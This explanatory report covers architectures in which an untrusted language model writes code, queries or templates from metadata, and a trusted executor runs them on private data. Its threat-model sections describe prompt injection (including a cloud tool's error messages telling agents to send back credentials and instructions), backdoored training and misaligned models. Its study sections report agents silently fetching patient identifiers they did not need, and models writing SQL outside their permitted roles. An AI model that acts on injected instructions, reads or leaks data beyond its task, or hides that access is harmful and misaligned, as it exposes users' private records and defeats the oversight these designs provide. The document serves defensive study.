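# Having untrusted AI models write procedures that trusted systems run on sensitive data

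## A model writes the procedure and something else runs it

A large language model can read data and reply with an answer, or it can write a program that another system runs on the data. To write the program, the model often needs only a description of the data, just as a contractor can write payroll software without knowing what anyone earns. Hospitals, banks and public bodies hold records that they are not allowed to share with outside companies, but many want to use the strongest models, which outside companies run.

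The *author model* is the less trusted model that writes the *procedure*. The procedure is usually code, but it can also be a database query, a template, a spreadsheet formula, a workflow or a page of written instructions. The *executor* is the trusted component that runs the procedure on the real data. It may be a programming-language interpreter, a database, a spreadsheet or another model. The *sensitive input* is the data that the executor may read but the author model may not. The *inference boundary* separates what the author model receives from what it doesn't.

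### Ten thousand bird strikes

*Metadata-Driven AI* (Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot, 2026) gives a small example that shows how all the parts work. The data is a public 1.2 MB table of 10,000 reports of wildlife striking aircraft, which US airports filed between 1990 and 2002. It has 14 columns, including airport, aircraft, date, species, phase of flight and repair cost. A user loads the file into an application on their own machine and asks which five species caused the highest total damage cost, and how many strikes each accounts for.

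The application first derives *metadata*, a description of the table that is sufficient for writing code to work with it. For a column of numbers, the metadata includes the type and range. For a column with few distinct values, such as the phase of flight, it lists those values, and for other text it includes the number of distinct values and three examples. The metadata is 4,018 bytes, or about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and providers bill for), which is about 1/300 the size of the table. It contains no row of the table, but its species names and cost range are real values.

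Next the application sends the author model the metadata, the user's question, and a note on the environment in which the program will run. The model cannot answer the question itself because it does not have the data, so it returns a short JavaScript program. The program goes through the rows to get a count and a summed cost for each species, then sorts the species by cost and keeps the top five. It also declares the two columns it depends on, species and total cost.

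The application then runs the program over all 10,000 rows, in an isolated part of a browser page on the user's machine. This is the answer it computed:

| Species | Total cost | Strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Canada goose | $15.4 million | 190 |
| Unidentified large bird | $10.4 million | 436 |
| Unidentified medium bird | $4.2 million | 3,372 |
| Rock pigeon | $3.3 million | 232 |
| Red-tailed hawk | $2.3 million | 100 |

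The user sees this table, but the author model does not. If the user wants a chart instead, the application requests a new program, which the author model again writes from the metadata alone.

Finally, the application stores the program with the question that produced it. When next year's reports arrive in a file with the same structure, the application checks that the two columns are present and runs the program again without involving a model. This check catches a renamed column before any wrong result appears, but it doesn't detect a change in units. If the airports have started to report costs in thousands of dollars, the ranking can be wrong without warning.

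Pawlak and colleagues call any program that a model returns in this way a "formula". "Procedure" is less ambiguous, because spreadsheets also have formulas, which have their own security problems.

### Why people work this way

The usual alternative is a code-interpreter agent, a model that writes code, runs it in the provider's environment, looks at the output and tries again. Such agents work well because they see the output, but the output also exposes data to the model through previews, printed values and error messages. Pawlak and colleagues point out that the design doesn't limit how much the model may see. That alone can rule out these agents for an organisation with medical or financial records. Pawlak and colleagues instead propose bringing the code to the data, a principle that predates language models. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, OpenSAFELY ran researchers' code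 on the health records of millions of patients in England.

Running a model at home would also avoid the outside company, but models small enough for ordinary hardware are often much weaker. *Should SLMs Be in the Driver's Seat?* (Radovič, Canini and Pejović, 2026) measured this on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent carries out everyday tasks through the interfaces of simulated apps. Working step by step as agents, no model below five billion parameters completed more than 5.9% of the tasks in the standard test set. A model with 12 billion parameters reached 73%, but its weights alone need about 6 GB of memory even when compressed, which is a lot for a phone.

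For simple questions about tables, the gap may be much smaller. Pawlak and colleagues had four model configurations write programs for three tasks, three times each. An eight-billion-parameter model on a laptop passed all nine runs, while one of the cloud models failed three. Nine runs each on one dataset are too few to rank the models, but they suggest that an organisation with simple questions could host its own model to write the programs. Keeping data secret from an outside provider would then no longer be a reason to use this method.

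Repeatability would remain an advantage, because a stored program gives the same output for the same input, and anyone who can read code can inspect how it produced that output. An assistant that decides afresh each time whether to read a file or write code for it may give different answers to the same request. If an analysis runs *R* times, starting a new agent session for every run also uses the model roughly *R* times as much as having it write one program and rerunning that program. For a single run, model use is about the same. In one case that Pawlak and colleagues describe, a wealth-management firm has the model write one extraction program for each bank's statement layout, then processes every later statement in that layout without AI.

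However, a program can only do what its author foresaw. Some tasks depend on what a message means, and a program written before anything has read the message can only match patterns fixed in advance. Radovič and colleagues also measured how much this limitation reduces task completion. With the strongest of their three cloud models, an agent that read every intermediate result completed 81.0% of the standard AppWorld tasks. The same model completed 45.8% when it wrote programs without seeing the data, and 60.7% when those programs could send narrow questions to a small model on the user's device, such as which of several items fits a description. On the harder test set, the three figures were 59.2%, 36.2% and 41.5%.

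So the arrangement is considerably less capable on open-ended tasks. Some designs include a local model in the executor, partly because it recovers some of the lost ability. Counting and sorting bird strikes doesn't require a local model, and neither does most work with tables.

### Five reasons to distrust the author model

A model that writes procedures can be untrusted for five separate reasons, and a defence against one may do nothing about another.

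The simplest concern, which applies even if the model itself is flawless, is that the company hosting it receives whatever users send. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, note that coding agents often get access to an entire project directory, which can include passwords and classified documents. With a third-party model, this material may go to a provider the user has no reason to trust.

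Models also make mistakes. In the bank-statement work, a procedure has to distinguish the lines that list a client's holdings from the lines that give subtotals. A smaller model kept doing this by looking for keywords, which is unsafe because a client may own shares in a company like TotalEnergies, whose name contains "total". A procedure that misreads such a line still runs normally and returns a plausible portfolio. Other mistakes expose data directly, even if nobody intends harm. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it collected the computer's variables in bulk and leaked live passwords.

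A third party may steer the model through *prompt injection*, which is text in the model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. For example, a line hidden in a CV could tell a screening model to approve the candidate. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this is hard to prevent. Programmers learned to stop SQL injection, an older attack in which a database treats data as a command, by having the database keep instructions separate from data. A language model cannot enforce that separation because it receives everything as one stream of tokens and predicts the next one. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection, and advises designers to limit what a misled model can do.

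NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* demonstrates the consequence for author models in a test of an analytics tool that used PandasAI, a library that turns questions about data into Python code and runs it. NVIDIA's security team wrote inputs that led the model to produce harmful code, which ran on the machine hosting the application despite the library's filters. Such inputs can also come from sources that look respectable. In December 2026, The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* reported that the cloud company's official command-line tool had returned error messages telling AI agents to send back the user's login name, the computer's public address and the agent's own instructions. There is no evidence that any agent complied. Alibaba Cloud described the messages as a countermeasure against automated abuse and promised to stop.

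Models have become harder for attackers to steer. The Decoder reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. That is a large improvement but still a weak basis for a guarantee, because the attacker chooses the timing and wording. An author model that reads only metadata is at least exposed to much less outside text than one that reads whole files.

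Somebody may have tampered with the model's training so that it writes bad procedures on certain subjects or whenever a particular trigger appears. The user would have little evidence of this, since the model could behave normally the rest of the time. A milder case arose in June 2026, though it involved a company's open policy rather than sabotage. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) describes a passage in Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude Fable 5. The company had added safeguards that made the model less effective at requests related to building frontier language models, and users couldn't tell when the safeguards affected them. Anthropic later told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and said it would make the safeguards visible. The case shows that a model's help can get worse on one subject without the user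 knowing, but it isn't evidence of how often anyone poisons training.

Finally, the model may pursue aims of its own, which researchers call misalignment. Odersky and colleagues list this among the causes of harm from agents, along with injection and plain error. In their design, they go further and treat the cloud model as a possible attacker that cooperates fully with other attackers. This is a sound way to design a defence, but they don't estimate how often a model writing a procedure would act against its user.

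These grounds for distrust call for defences of different strengths. A few tests and a careful reader have a fair chance of finding an honest mistake, because nobody has tried to hide it, but code from a steered, poisoned or misaligned model may have been shaped to get past those same checks. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) draws a similar distinction. It calls a component "benign" if its violations can be assumed to be accidental, and "untrusted" if it comes from an unknown or suspicious source and should be treated as deliberately malicious. Much of the disagreement about author models is about which of the two they are.

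### What "trusted" means

The executor is "trusted" in the sense used in computer security. Shirey defines a trusted component as one that enforces the security policy on other components, so that the system's security depends on its working flawlessly. Shirey reserves "trustworthy" for a trusted system whose behaviour has also been validated in a convincing way, such as through formal analysis or code review. Red Hat's *What is a Trusted Computing Base?* (2021) similarly describes a trusted component as one you have to trust, whether or not you should. Calling the executor "trusted" therefore states an assumption and does not certify that it works flawlessly.

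The *trusted computing base* is everything that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. In the bird-strike case, it includes the application, which derives the metadata and controls what gets sent; the browser, which has to keep the program isolated; and the operating system and hardware below. The design is attractive because the author model stays outside the base, so secrecy should hold even if the model is malicious. Red Hat advises keeping the base small because each added component is another single point of failure. Odersky and colleagues list the trusted parts of their system, TACIT, as a compiler, a library, the runtime and, optionally, a local model.

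*The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026), a study of software for running models at home, found that running a model on your own machine is only one of several conditions for privacy, though people often assume it is enough. A prompt also passes through the code that loads the model, through memory, through whatever the application saves to disk, and through a serving interface that several programs may share. On 4 July 2026, the study counted 32,723 installations of Ollama, a popular program for running local models, that anyone on the internet could reach, though this doesn't show that any of them leaked data. An organisation that lets a local model read its sensitive inputs adds all of this software to its trusted computing base, perhaps without noticing.

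### The argument

The case for the whole arrangement comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

Premise 1: The author model does not receive the sensitive inputs.

Premise 2: The executor lets the procedure do only what it has permission to do.

Premise 3: The procedure does what the user asked and nothing else.

Premise 4: Someone can establish premise 3 at acceptable cost.

Conclusion: The user gains the model's skill without exposing the data to it.

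The first two premises are independent, though both concern keeping data in. *PlanTwin* (2026), a proposal for limiting what cloud models see, observes that safeguards in current coding agents mainly restrict what the agent can do. Claude Code uses the operating system to restrict file and network access, and OpenAI's Codex works in a cloud sandbox with internet access turned off. The cloud model still commonly reads the raw files inside these restricted environments, so such a tool may satisfy premise 2 very well but fail premise 1. An organisation could also satisfy premise 1 by sending a model only column names, then fail premise 2 by running the resulting code on a server with an open internet connection.

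Premise 1 is also a matter of degree. The bird-strike metadata included real species names and a real maximum cost, and in the bank-statement case the layout description was an entire sample statement. The firm sensibly used non-critical statements of its own, but some content still crossed the boundary.

In the bird strike example, the first two premises are nearly enough to keep the data safe, whatever the procedure contains, because the model never gets the data and the program was only permitted to hand a result to the user. Many useful procedures need wider permissions, such as to query an outside service, write to a shared file or send a message. Once a procedure may send something, its permissions no longer determine what it sends, so secrecy also depends on premise 3.

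The conclusion also requires that the user gain something, and a wrong answer doesn't help the user even if the data stays private. The bird-strike program counted an empty cost field as zero. That is correct if the airport left the field blank because the strike did no damage. If the airport left it blank because nobody had worked out the bill, the totals are too low, and the error could be larger for some species than for others. A sandbox won't detect this error, because the program did only what it was permitted to do. Someone who knows what the blank means has to check how the code treats it.

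The bird-strike program is about ten lines long, and a person who reads JavaScript can check it in a minute or two. But the arrangement appeals most to people who cannot write such programs, and they cannot read them either. Pawlak and colleagues concede that users cannot be expected to review every procedure, and name the sandbox and its controlled outlet as the main protection, so they rely on premise 2 where premise 4 is weak. Reuse helps somewhat, because an hour of an expert's time is a lot to spend on checking the answer to one question but very little for an extraction program that will run on every statement a bank sends until the bank changes its layout.

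## What the model still learns about data it never sees

Premise 1 is only as reliable as the inference boundary. Pawlak and colleagues place that boundary at the orchestrator, a trusted piece of software that composes every request to the author model. The model learns about the data only through those requests, so an organisation that logs them can read exactly what the model received. Information can still cross the boundary in metadata, in the error messages and logs that help the model repair its code, and in whatever the user types.

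### What a description gives away

Pawlak and colleagues ran their software on four public datasets to measure how much metadata reaches the model. If a text column has at most 50 distinct values, the software lists them all.

| Dataset | Rows | Raw data (bytes) | Metadata (bytes) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird strikes | 10,000 | 1,213,329 | 4,018 | 302 times |
| Seattle weather | 1,461 | 48,219 | 361 | 134 times |
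| Disasters | 803 | 18,840 | 318 | 59 times |
| Health and income | 187 | 8,605 | 409 | 21 times |

The reduction is larger for long tables because a column's description has a maximum size, however many rows the column has. Short tables get much less protection. If a clinic has 40 patients, no column can have more than 40 distinct values, so the software could send every patient's name and every diagnosis, though not which diagnosis belongs to whom.

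Bytes are also a poor measure of secrecy. The top of a salary range takes a few bytes, but it is exactly what the best-paid employee earns. Pawlak and colleagues didn't test what someone could work out about a person from the real values in the metadata.

An organisation can send the model only the names and types of its database columns, but even those can be sensitive. *MaskSQL* (Abedini, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who asks a remote model for a database query that counts the HIV-positive patients a hospital admitted. No patient record leaves the hospital, but the model's provider learns that the database has a column for HIV status and that somebody is asking about it.

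People who build systems that turn questions into database queries also have a strong incentive to send the model more about the data. *ReToolSQL* (2026) calls the quality of the database description the "single largest determinant" of a correct query, and prefers descriptions with value ranges, common values and examples to bare lists of columns. *SIRIUS-SQL* (2026) sends up to six real values per column. It samples some and picks others that resemble words in the user's question, so a question that names a patient could put matching names from the database into the request.

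By contrast, Pawlak and colleagues report from experience, without measurements, that column names and a few statistics were often enough, and that showing the model more sometimes made the result worse. Both views may be right, because the tasks differ. A program that ranks species by cost can group the rows by whatever names it finds, but a query that filters rows has to match the stored text exactly. One database in *SIRIUS-SQL* has a column called "frequency" that contains Czech phrases, which a model would have little chance of guessing from the column's name alone.

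One way round this is to send placeholders and restore the real names locally. In *MaskSQL*, a small model on the user's side finds the sensitive words in a question and matches them to tables, columns and values. Software then swaps each for a symbol, so the remote model gets something like "How many T1 did the V1 T3 with C3 as V2?" It writes a query in the same symbols, and the software puts the real names back before running it. Abedini and colleagues tried this on 300 difficult questions, with GPT-4.1 as the remote model:

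| What the remote model received | Correct queries |
|---|---|
| The question and database description as written | 75.7% |
| The same, with people's names, occupations and places masked | 62.7% |
| The same, with all names and values masked | 55.7% |
| Nothing (the best system that used only small local models) | 50.7% |

Full masking therefore lowered the remote model's score by 20 percentage points, to only five points above the local model's score when working alone. The local model also caught just 61% of the sensitive words in the questions, so the rest reached the remote model unmasked. When Abedini and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to guess the masked words from context, it recovered about a quarter of them. Even when they masked every sensitive word correctly, it recovered about 14%. These are 2025 models, and a stronger one might write better queries from symbols but also be better at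 guessing what the symbols stand for.

### Error messages, results and pasted rows

Generated code often fails the first time, and the value that caused the failure is often the most useful clue. For example, a program that cannot read a date may stop with an error message that contains the date. Pawlak and colleagues tell the model to write document-reading programs that log what they read at each step, because otherwise nobody can find out where the extraction went wrong. Sending those logs back to the model also sends it some of the document.

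Their software returns syntax errors to the model automatically, which is fairly safe because a syntax error is about the code, not the data. It sends back logs and samples of output only if the application's developer enables this, and it doesn't yet remove sensitive values from them. Without that feedback, the user has to describe the problem in their own words.

*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes Baya, a system in which a model plans a whole web task as a program and gets limited feedback if the program fails. The model receives its old code and an error message generated by the trusted interface, such as a note that a product search failed, but no text from the website. The program can also report how many results it found without revealing them, so the model can distinguish an empty search from a broken one. The model can then try again, up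 to three times. A count still reveals some information about the data, but much less than a log would.

Some applications send results to the model on purpose. Pawlak and colleagues describe a dashboard for European cities in which a model explains charts in words, so it needs some of the figures. Trusted code computes a summary of limited size, and a setting for each indicator determines whether the summary includes actual values or only directions and shares. Pawlak and colleagues point out that the highest, lowest and latest values in a series are individual observations. Revealing them hardly matters when the series is a city's monthly waste, but it would matter if the series were one patient's blood pressure.

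Users can also expose data to the model by pasting a few rows into the request to show what they mean. The orchestrator has the data, so it can check the request for matching text and refuse to send it if it finds any. This should catch copied text but is much less likely to catch a user's own description of a patient.

### How health researchers already do this

For years, OpenSAFELY has kept people who write code away from the data. *Understanding ehrQL Feature Usage in OpenSAFELY for Health Research* (Okafor, 2025) reports that the platform supports analysis of over 58 million patient records in England and that about 65 projects had used its query language, ehrQL, by summer 2025.

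According to the Bennett Institute (2025), the Oxford group behind OpenSAFELY, researchers write ehrQL code to select the data, then analysis code in a language such as Python or R. They test both on dummy data on their own computers, put the code on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and submit it. OpenSAFELY runs the code on the real records inside a secure environment. Researchers can see the resulting tables, graphs and log files, but only inside that environment.

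To take a result out, the researcher needs approval from two output checkers, because even a summary can identify someone, for example if a table shows one case of a rare disease in a small town. The Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) describes the process. Researchers first check their own results and explain each file in a form. The checkers, who have both passed an exam, then approve the file, ask for changes or reject it. Most checks take under 30 minutes, and most requests are finished within seven days.

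The dummy data is safer than the metadata in the bird-strike example because it doesn't come from real records. The Bennett Institute's *Why ehrQL* (2023) explains that the software works backwards from the researcher's query and invents records that would produce enough results to test it. However, OpenSAFELY's *What is dummy data?* warns that invented records may lack the impossible dates and missing entries of real ones, so code that works on dummy data can still fail on patients' records. Metadata can give programmers better information about such flaws. For example, the bird-strike description included the fact that 2,836 reports gave no speed, which reveals very little about any single report.

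DataSHIELD, a system for studies whose records are spread across several institutions, relies much less on human checkers. The analyst sends a command to every institution, and each runs it on its own records and returns only aggregate statistics. *Deep generative models in DataSHIELD* (2020) notes that a linear regression run this way gives the same result as one run on pooled records. The analyst can run only functions that developers have vetted, and *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) reports that the servers check the output of every function in real time.

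Aggregate statistics can still reveal facts about individuals. *Revolutionizing Medical Data Sharing Using Advanced Privacy Enhancing Technologies* (2020) warns that this kind of analysis remains open to inference attacks, in which someone deduces those facts from the statistics, and that repeated exchanges can increase the risk. DataSHIELD therefore also restricts who can query the data, requiring organisations to accept its terms of use and seek ethics approval.

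### What changes when a model writes the code

Pawlak and colleagues present their design as a version of this practice in which metadata replaces the dummy data and the orchestrator checks the outputs. A model writes the procedures instead of a trained researcher, so people who cannot program can use the method. OpenSAFELY can train a researcher, and DataSHIELD can turn away an organisation that doesn't accept its terms, but a data owner has little control over what happens to a request once it is sent to a hosted model.

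Repairing code is also harder for a model. An OpenSAFELY researcher can read the logs inside the secure environment, but a model in the cloud can read them only if they are sent out. A model may also request feedback every few seconds, and two people need up to half an hour per check, so software has to do the checking.

OpenSAFELY's method would, however, suit a cloud model well for the first draft of the code. The Bennett Institute's *How OpenSAFELY makes reproducible research easier* (2024) notes that researchers can share their code without checking it for confidential information, because they developed it on dummy data. A model that saw only the dummy data and the documentation would learn nothing about any patient.

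*FedReady* (Xu, Roth and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from NVIDIA that prepares data at separate hospitals so that they can train a shared model without pooling their records. AI agents write the code that converts each hospital's data to a common format. The messages between sites leave out patient records, file locations and the meaning of local codes. But a hosted model writes the conversion code, and when it reads local files, its provider may receive excerpts from records, file locations and error reports. Xu and colleagues disclose this and say they haven't audited everything the provider received. They used public datasets to simulate the hospitals, so their tests exposed no confidential records. A real hospital with the same setup could truthfully say that it sent no records to the other hospitals, even though excerpts from some had gone to the company hosting the model.

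The model can instead run inside the secure environment. Researchers from University College London tested this with models that run on ordinary computers, and reported the results in a post for DARE UK, a British programme for research with sensitive data. The models had to turn raw survey answers into 102 variables ready for analysis, which had taken experienced researchers thousands of lines of code. The strongest models completed up to 87.9% of the tasks. Smaller ones were much more likely to write code that ran normally but gave wrong results. For an organisation with suitable hardware, running a model inside the secure environment is a serious alternative to sending descriptions to the cloud.

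### Anthropic's version

Many AI agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to other software. Normally, every result from that software passes through the model. If a user asks an agent to copy a meeting transcript from Google Drive into Salesforce, a customer database, the model reads the whole transcript and writes it out again. For a two-hour meeting, that could add 50,000 tokens.

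In *Code execution with MCP* (November 2025), Anthropic proposes that the agent write a short program to do the copying instead. The transcript then goes from one service to the other without entering the model's context. Anthropic's main argument is that this costs less. In its example, token use falls from 150,000 to 2,000, mostly because the agent no longer loads the description of every available tool.

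Privacy also improves, because intermediate results stay where the code runs unless the program logs or returns them. For more sensitive work, the software that connects the model to its tools can replace names, email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders before the model sees them. The software restores the real details when the program passes the data to another service.

This is weaker than Pawlak and colleagues' boundary because the model writes the program that determines what gets logged. In another of Anthropic's examples, the agent filters a spreadsheet of 10,000 rows and then looks at five of them. This saves tokens, but those five rows still reach the model. The placeholders help if the software recognises every sensitive detail, and Anthropic gives no figures on how often it does. An operator who needs a firm boundary has to separately control what the code returns to the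 model. Anthropic also leaves the operator to provide a secure place to run the code, with monitoring and resource limits.

### Agents that can look for themselves

An agent with direct access to the data has no such inference boundary, so privacy depends on whether it follows its instructions about what to read. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents were generally careful with obviously sensitive material. One task, for example, required them to remove passwords and card numbers from employee files before passing anything on. But even an agent that does this perfectly has already read the passwords, and if it runs in the cloud, its provider has received them.

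In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) measured how often agents read patient identifiers they don't need. They created 100 synthetic patients, each with invented identifiers that software could recognise in an answer. Agents had one tool for clinical information, one for laboratory results and one for identifiers such as names and addresses. The identifier tool's description included an instruction to use it only if a task required it. Agents needed no identifiers for five tasks, such as assessing kidney function, but did need them for four others, such as looking up a record number.

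Lee and colleagues varied the instructions from a plain assistant prompt to a strict institutional policy, and also included an adversarial prompt that told the agent to gather everything. They phrased the user's request in seven ways, some of which pushed the agent to ignore the rules. With five models, and several wordings for three of them, this came to 374,000 trials. The researchers counted access as "silent" if the agent fetched identifiers but none appeared in its answer. These are the rates for the five tasks that needed no identifiers, leaving out the adversarial prompt:

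| Model | Fetched identifiers unnecessarily | Did so silently |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |

The figures for GPT-5.5 are averages of its results at the three levels of instruction. Most requests in the experiment were designed to make the agent fetch identifiers, so the rates don't show how often agents would do so in an ordinary hospital. The three weaker models fetched identifiers unnecessarily in 0.3–1.3% of trials when the request was direct, and in 43–76% when the user falsely claimed that all tool use had been approved.

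The strict policy reduced unnecessary access in these three models to between 1.3% and 6.7% of trials. In roughly half to nine tenths of those cases, the answer contained no identifiers, so someone who checked only the answers would have missed the access. OpenSAFELY's checkers can rely on inspecting results because the researcher never had the records, but an agent's model has already seen whatever the agent fetched by the time anyone checks its answer. Answers were no more complete overall when the agent had fetched identifiers.

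The results for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 suggest that a good model with clear instructions can be very restrained. However, Lee and colleagues tested these two with only one set of wordings. Claude Opus 4.8, when told to access identifiers only when strictly necessary, also failed to fetch them in 15.4% of the trials that required them.

The researchers then tested a check before each access by asking a model to approve or block 5,188 attempts by DeepSeek V4 Pro to fetch identifiers under the strict policy. The checking model did not see the identifiers. When DeepSeek V4 Pro judged its own attempts, it let through 0.9% of the unnecessary ones and blocked 1.3% of the necessary ones. Claude Opus 4.8 let through no unnecessary attempts and blocked 0.6% of the necessary ones. These are best-case figures because the checking models had the same rule that the researchers used to label the tasks.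 A fixed rule based on the type of task made no errors because it used the labels themselves.

An organisation that knows in advance which tasks need identifiers doesn't need a model to judge each request. Lee and colleagues recommend leaving the identifier tool out of workflows that don't need it, so that the agent doesn't decide whether to use it. This works only if identifiers are stored separately from the rest of the data. Clinical notes often mention patients by name, so an agent that reads a note for its medical content also sees the name.

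## Programs, queries, templates and written instructions as forms of procedure

The form of a procedure limits the harm it can do, even before anyone checks it. For example, if an author model can reply only with a chart type and the name of an indicator, it cannot delete a file or contact a server, even if it is malicious, because such a reply cannot express those actions.

Pawlak and colleagues distinguish two forms of procedure. In the *executable form*, the author model writes a program in a general-purpose programming language, and the executor has to be a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what the program can reach. In the *declarative form*, the model describes the required result in a fixed vocabulary, and a trusted function written in advance by developers interprets the description.

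### One question in two forms

The bird-strike program is executable. The declarative version of the same request contains only a few settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Group by | Wildlife species |
| Calculate | Number of strikes, sum of total cost |
| Sort by | Cost |
| Keep | 5 |

A function that groups and sums rows can use these settings to produce the same five species. It can answer many similar questions, but it cannot give costs in today's money unless its developers included an adjustment for inflation. A program could make that adjustment, and it could also read a PDF or calculate areas on a map.

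The two forms also differ in who decides how to treat a blank cost. In the first form, the author model wrote the program to count blanks as zero, and it could write the next one differently. In the declarative form, the developers decide once, inside the function. A bad choice there affects every answer, but a reviewer has only one place to check.

A malicious author model could still pick the wrong column, or one that the user isn't allowed to see, so the function has to check permissions. The function also becomes part of the trusted computing base. Pawlak and colleagues call the declarative form "safe out of the box", which is fair as a claim about hostile code, but a declarative procedure can still give wrong answers.

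The underlying principle is much older than language models. In *The Rule of Least Power*, Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn (2006) advised web publishers to use the least powerful language that suits the purpose, because you typically can't determine what a program in a fully general language will do without running it, whereas anyone can write software to analyse a simple declarative description. They also warned that clumsy workarounds for a language that is too limited create complexity of their own.

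### Charts for eight cities

The dashboards that Pawlak and colleagues describe for eight European cities use the declarative form. If a city official asks for a chart of the residual waste share over time, the author model receives a catalogue with the identifier, name, unit and thresholds of each city indicator, but no values. It returns a short specification that includes a chart type and an indicator.

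Trusted software checks that the platform has this type of chart and that the indicator is in the catalogue. It then fills in the layout and units, and stores the chart when the official saves the dashboard. Whenever someone opens the dashboard, the software fetches the current values and draws the chart without using a model. The platform needs no sandbox because it never runs code from the model, but officials can use only the chart types that developers have built.

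The assistant that explains charts is even more restricted, because the model writes no procedure and developers wrote the function that computes the statistics. Software checks that every number in the model's explanation appears among the computed figures. In one example, all 11 numbers matched. When the researchers changed a low of 14.82% to 13.9%, the software removed the sentence. The check would not catch a correct number attached to the wrong quantity.

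Google's *Introducing A2UI* (2025) applies the declarative form to user interfaces that come from another organisation's agent. Applications used to run such an agent's web code in an isolated frame. With A2UI, the agent sends a description of the interface, and the application draws it from its own catalogue of approved components, such as buttons and text fields. Google claims only that this helps reduce the risk. That limited claim seems right, because an agent can still use approved components to request information that the user shouldn't give.

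### Database queries

The best-known declarative procedures are queries in SQL, the standard database language. In *text-to-SQL*, a model writes the query from a question and a description of the database, and the database engine is the executor. SQL can do much more than a chart specification, including changing data as well as reading it. *THOR* (2025), a paper presenting a text-to-SQL system, warns that a mistaken update or delete command could corrupt live data, and calls for enforced read-only execution.

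*Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey, recommends the same restriction, along with checking each query before it runs. Its list of threats includes users whose questions lead the model to write malicious queries, and instructions planted in a database record for the model to read later. A system that sends the model only table and column names mostly avoids the second threat, since the model never reads the records.

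Read-only access still leaves open which data a query may read. Databases usually handle this with roles. A sales analyst, for example, may be able to read the sales table but not the details of employees. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, tested whether models respect such limits when they write queries. They added roles and permissions to three collections of questions, covering 53 databases, and included each role's permissions in the prompt. The model had to write a permitted query or refuse. This table shows how often it broke the rules, either by answering a question it should have refused or by using data outside the role's permissions:

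| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 21.2% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 49.7% | 65.9% | 73.2% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Violations became more common as queries combined more tables. Sometimes a model applied the rules correctly in its reasoning but still wrote the forbidden query.

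A database that enforces its own permissions rejects an unauthorised query whatever the model was told, so the user gets an error instead of the data. Permissions therefore belong in the executor, and repeating them in the prompt is useful mainly to avoid failed requests. However, Fei and colleagues point out that even when permissions are enforced, someone who cannot read salaries may be able to work them out from hourly wages and hours worked.

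A model writes one token at a time, so software can also restrict the form of a procedure by blocking any token that would break a rule. *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (2026) uses this to rule out queries that use forbidden columns. The guarantee covers single queries in a limited part of SQL, so it doesn't stop someone from combining the answers to several permitted queries. The software also has to run where the model generates its text, which an organisation that rents a model may not be able to arrange.

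### Templates

A template is a fixed text with blanks. An author model could write a clinic's appointment letter with blanks for the patient's name and the date, and trusted software could fill them in from the records. If the software only copies values into blanks, the template can do little harm. It could put a diagnosis in the subject line of an email, but a reviewer can find that by checking where each blank appears.

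Many template languages also allow embedded logic, such as a paragraph that appears only if a test was positive, a loop over several appointments or a call to a function. Each addition makes the template more like a program, and a template that can call arbitrary functions needs the same confinement as a program, even if it looks like a letter. Spreadsheets raise a similar problem, because a cell that seems to contain text can contain a formula that the spreadsheet evaluates.

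Developers can instead write the templates, leaving the model only to choose one and fill in the blanks. *Are LLMs Overkill for Databases?* (Li, Mimno and Jo, 2026) examined how far this could go for SQL by replacing the names and values in 20,489 queries from 376 databases with placeholders and counting the distinct patterns that remained. The 140 most common patterns covered half of the queries, 605 covered 70%, and 2,565 covered 90%.

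Experts could realistically review a few hundred templates, so an organisation could answer most routine questions without running any SQL that a model wrote. It would have to answer the remaining questions another way or refuse them. These proportions may not hold in a real company, since most of the queries came from research benchmarks and a model generated about a tenth of them. The model could still choose the wrong template or column.

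### Workflows that join services

A workflow connects several steps, often across different services. Pawlak and colleagues describe one that looks for French companies with room for solar panels. The author model wrote a program that fetches building outlines from the national mapping agency and car parks from OpenStreetMap, then calculates how much of each lies on a company's land. The model saw only descriptions of the services. The program runs for hundreds of companies. A trusted proxy lets it contact only services on an approved list. The proxy also holds the passwords, so they never appear in the program.

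*Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the author model less freedom. A person describes the workflow in a structured text file. The system then selects tested templates for tasks such as database connections and retries, and the model writes only the business logic, typically 20 to 50 lines. The result is executable, but the model cannot invent its own way of connecting to a database.

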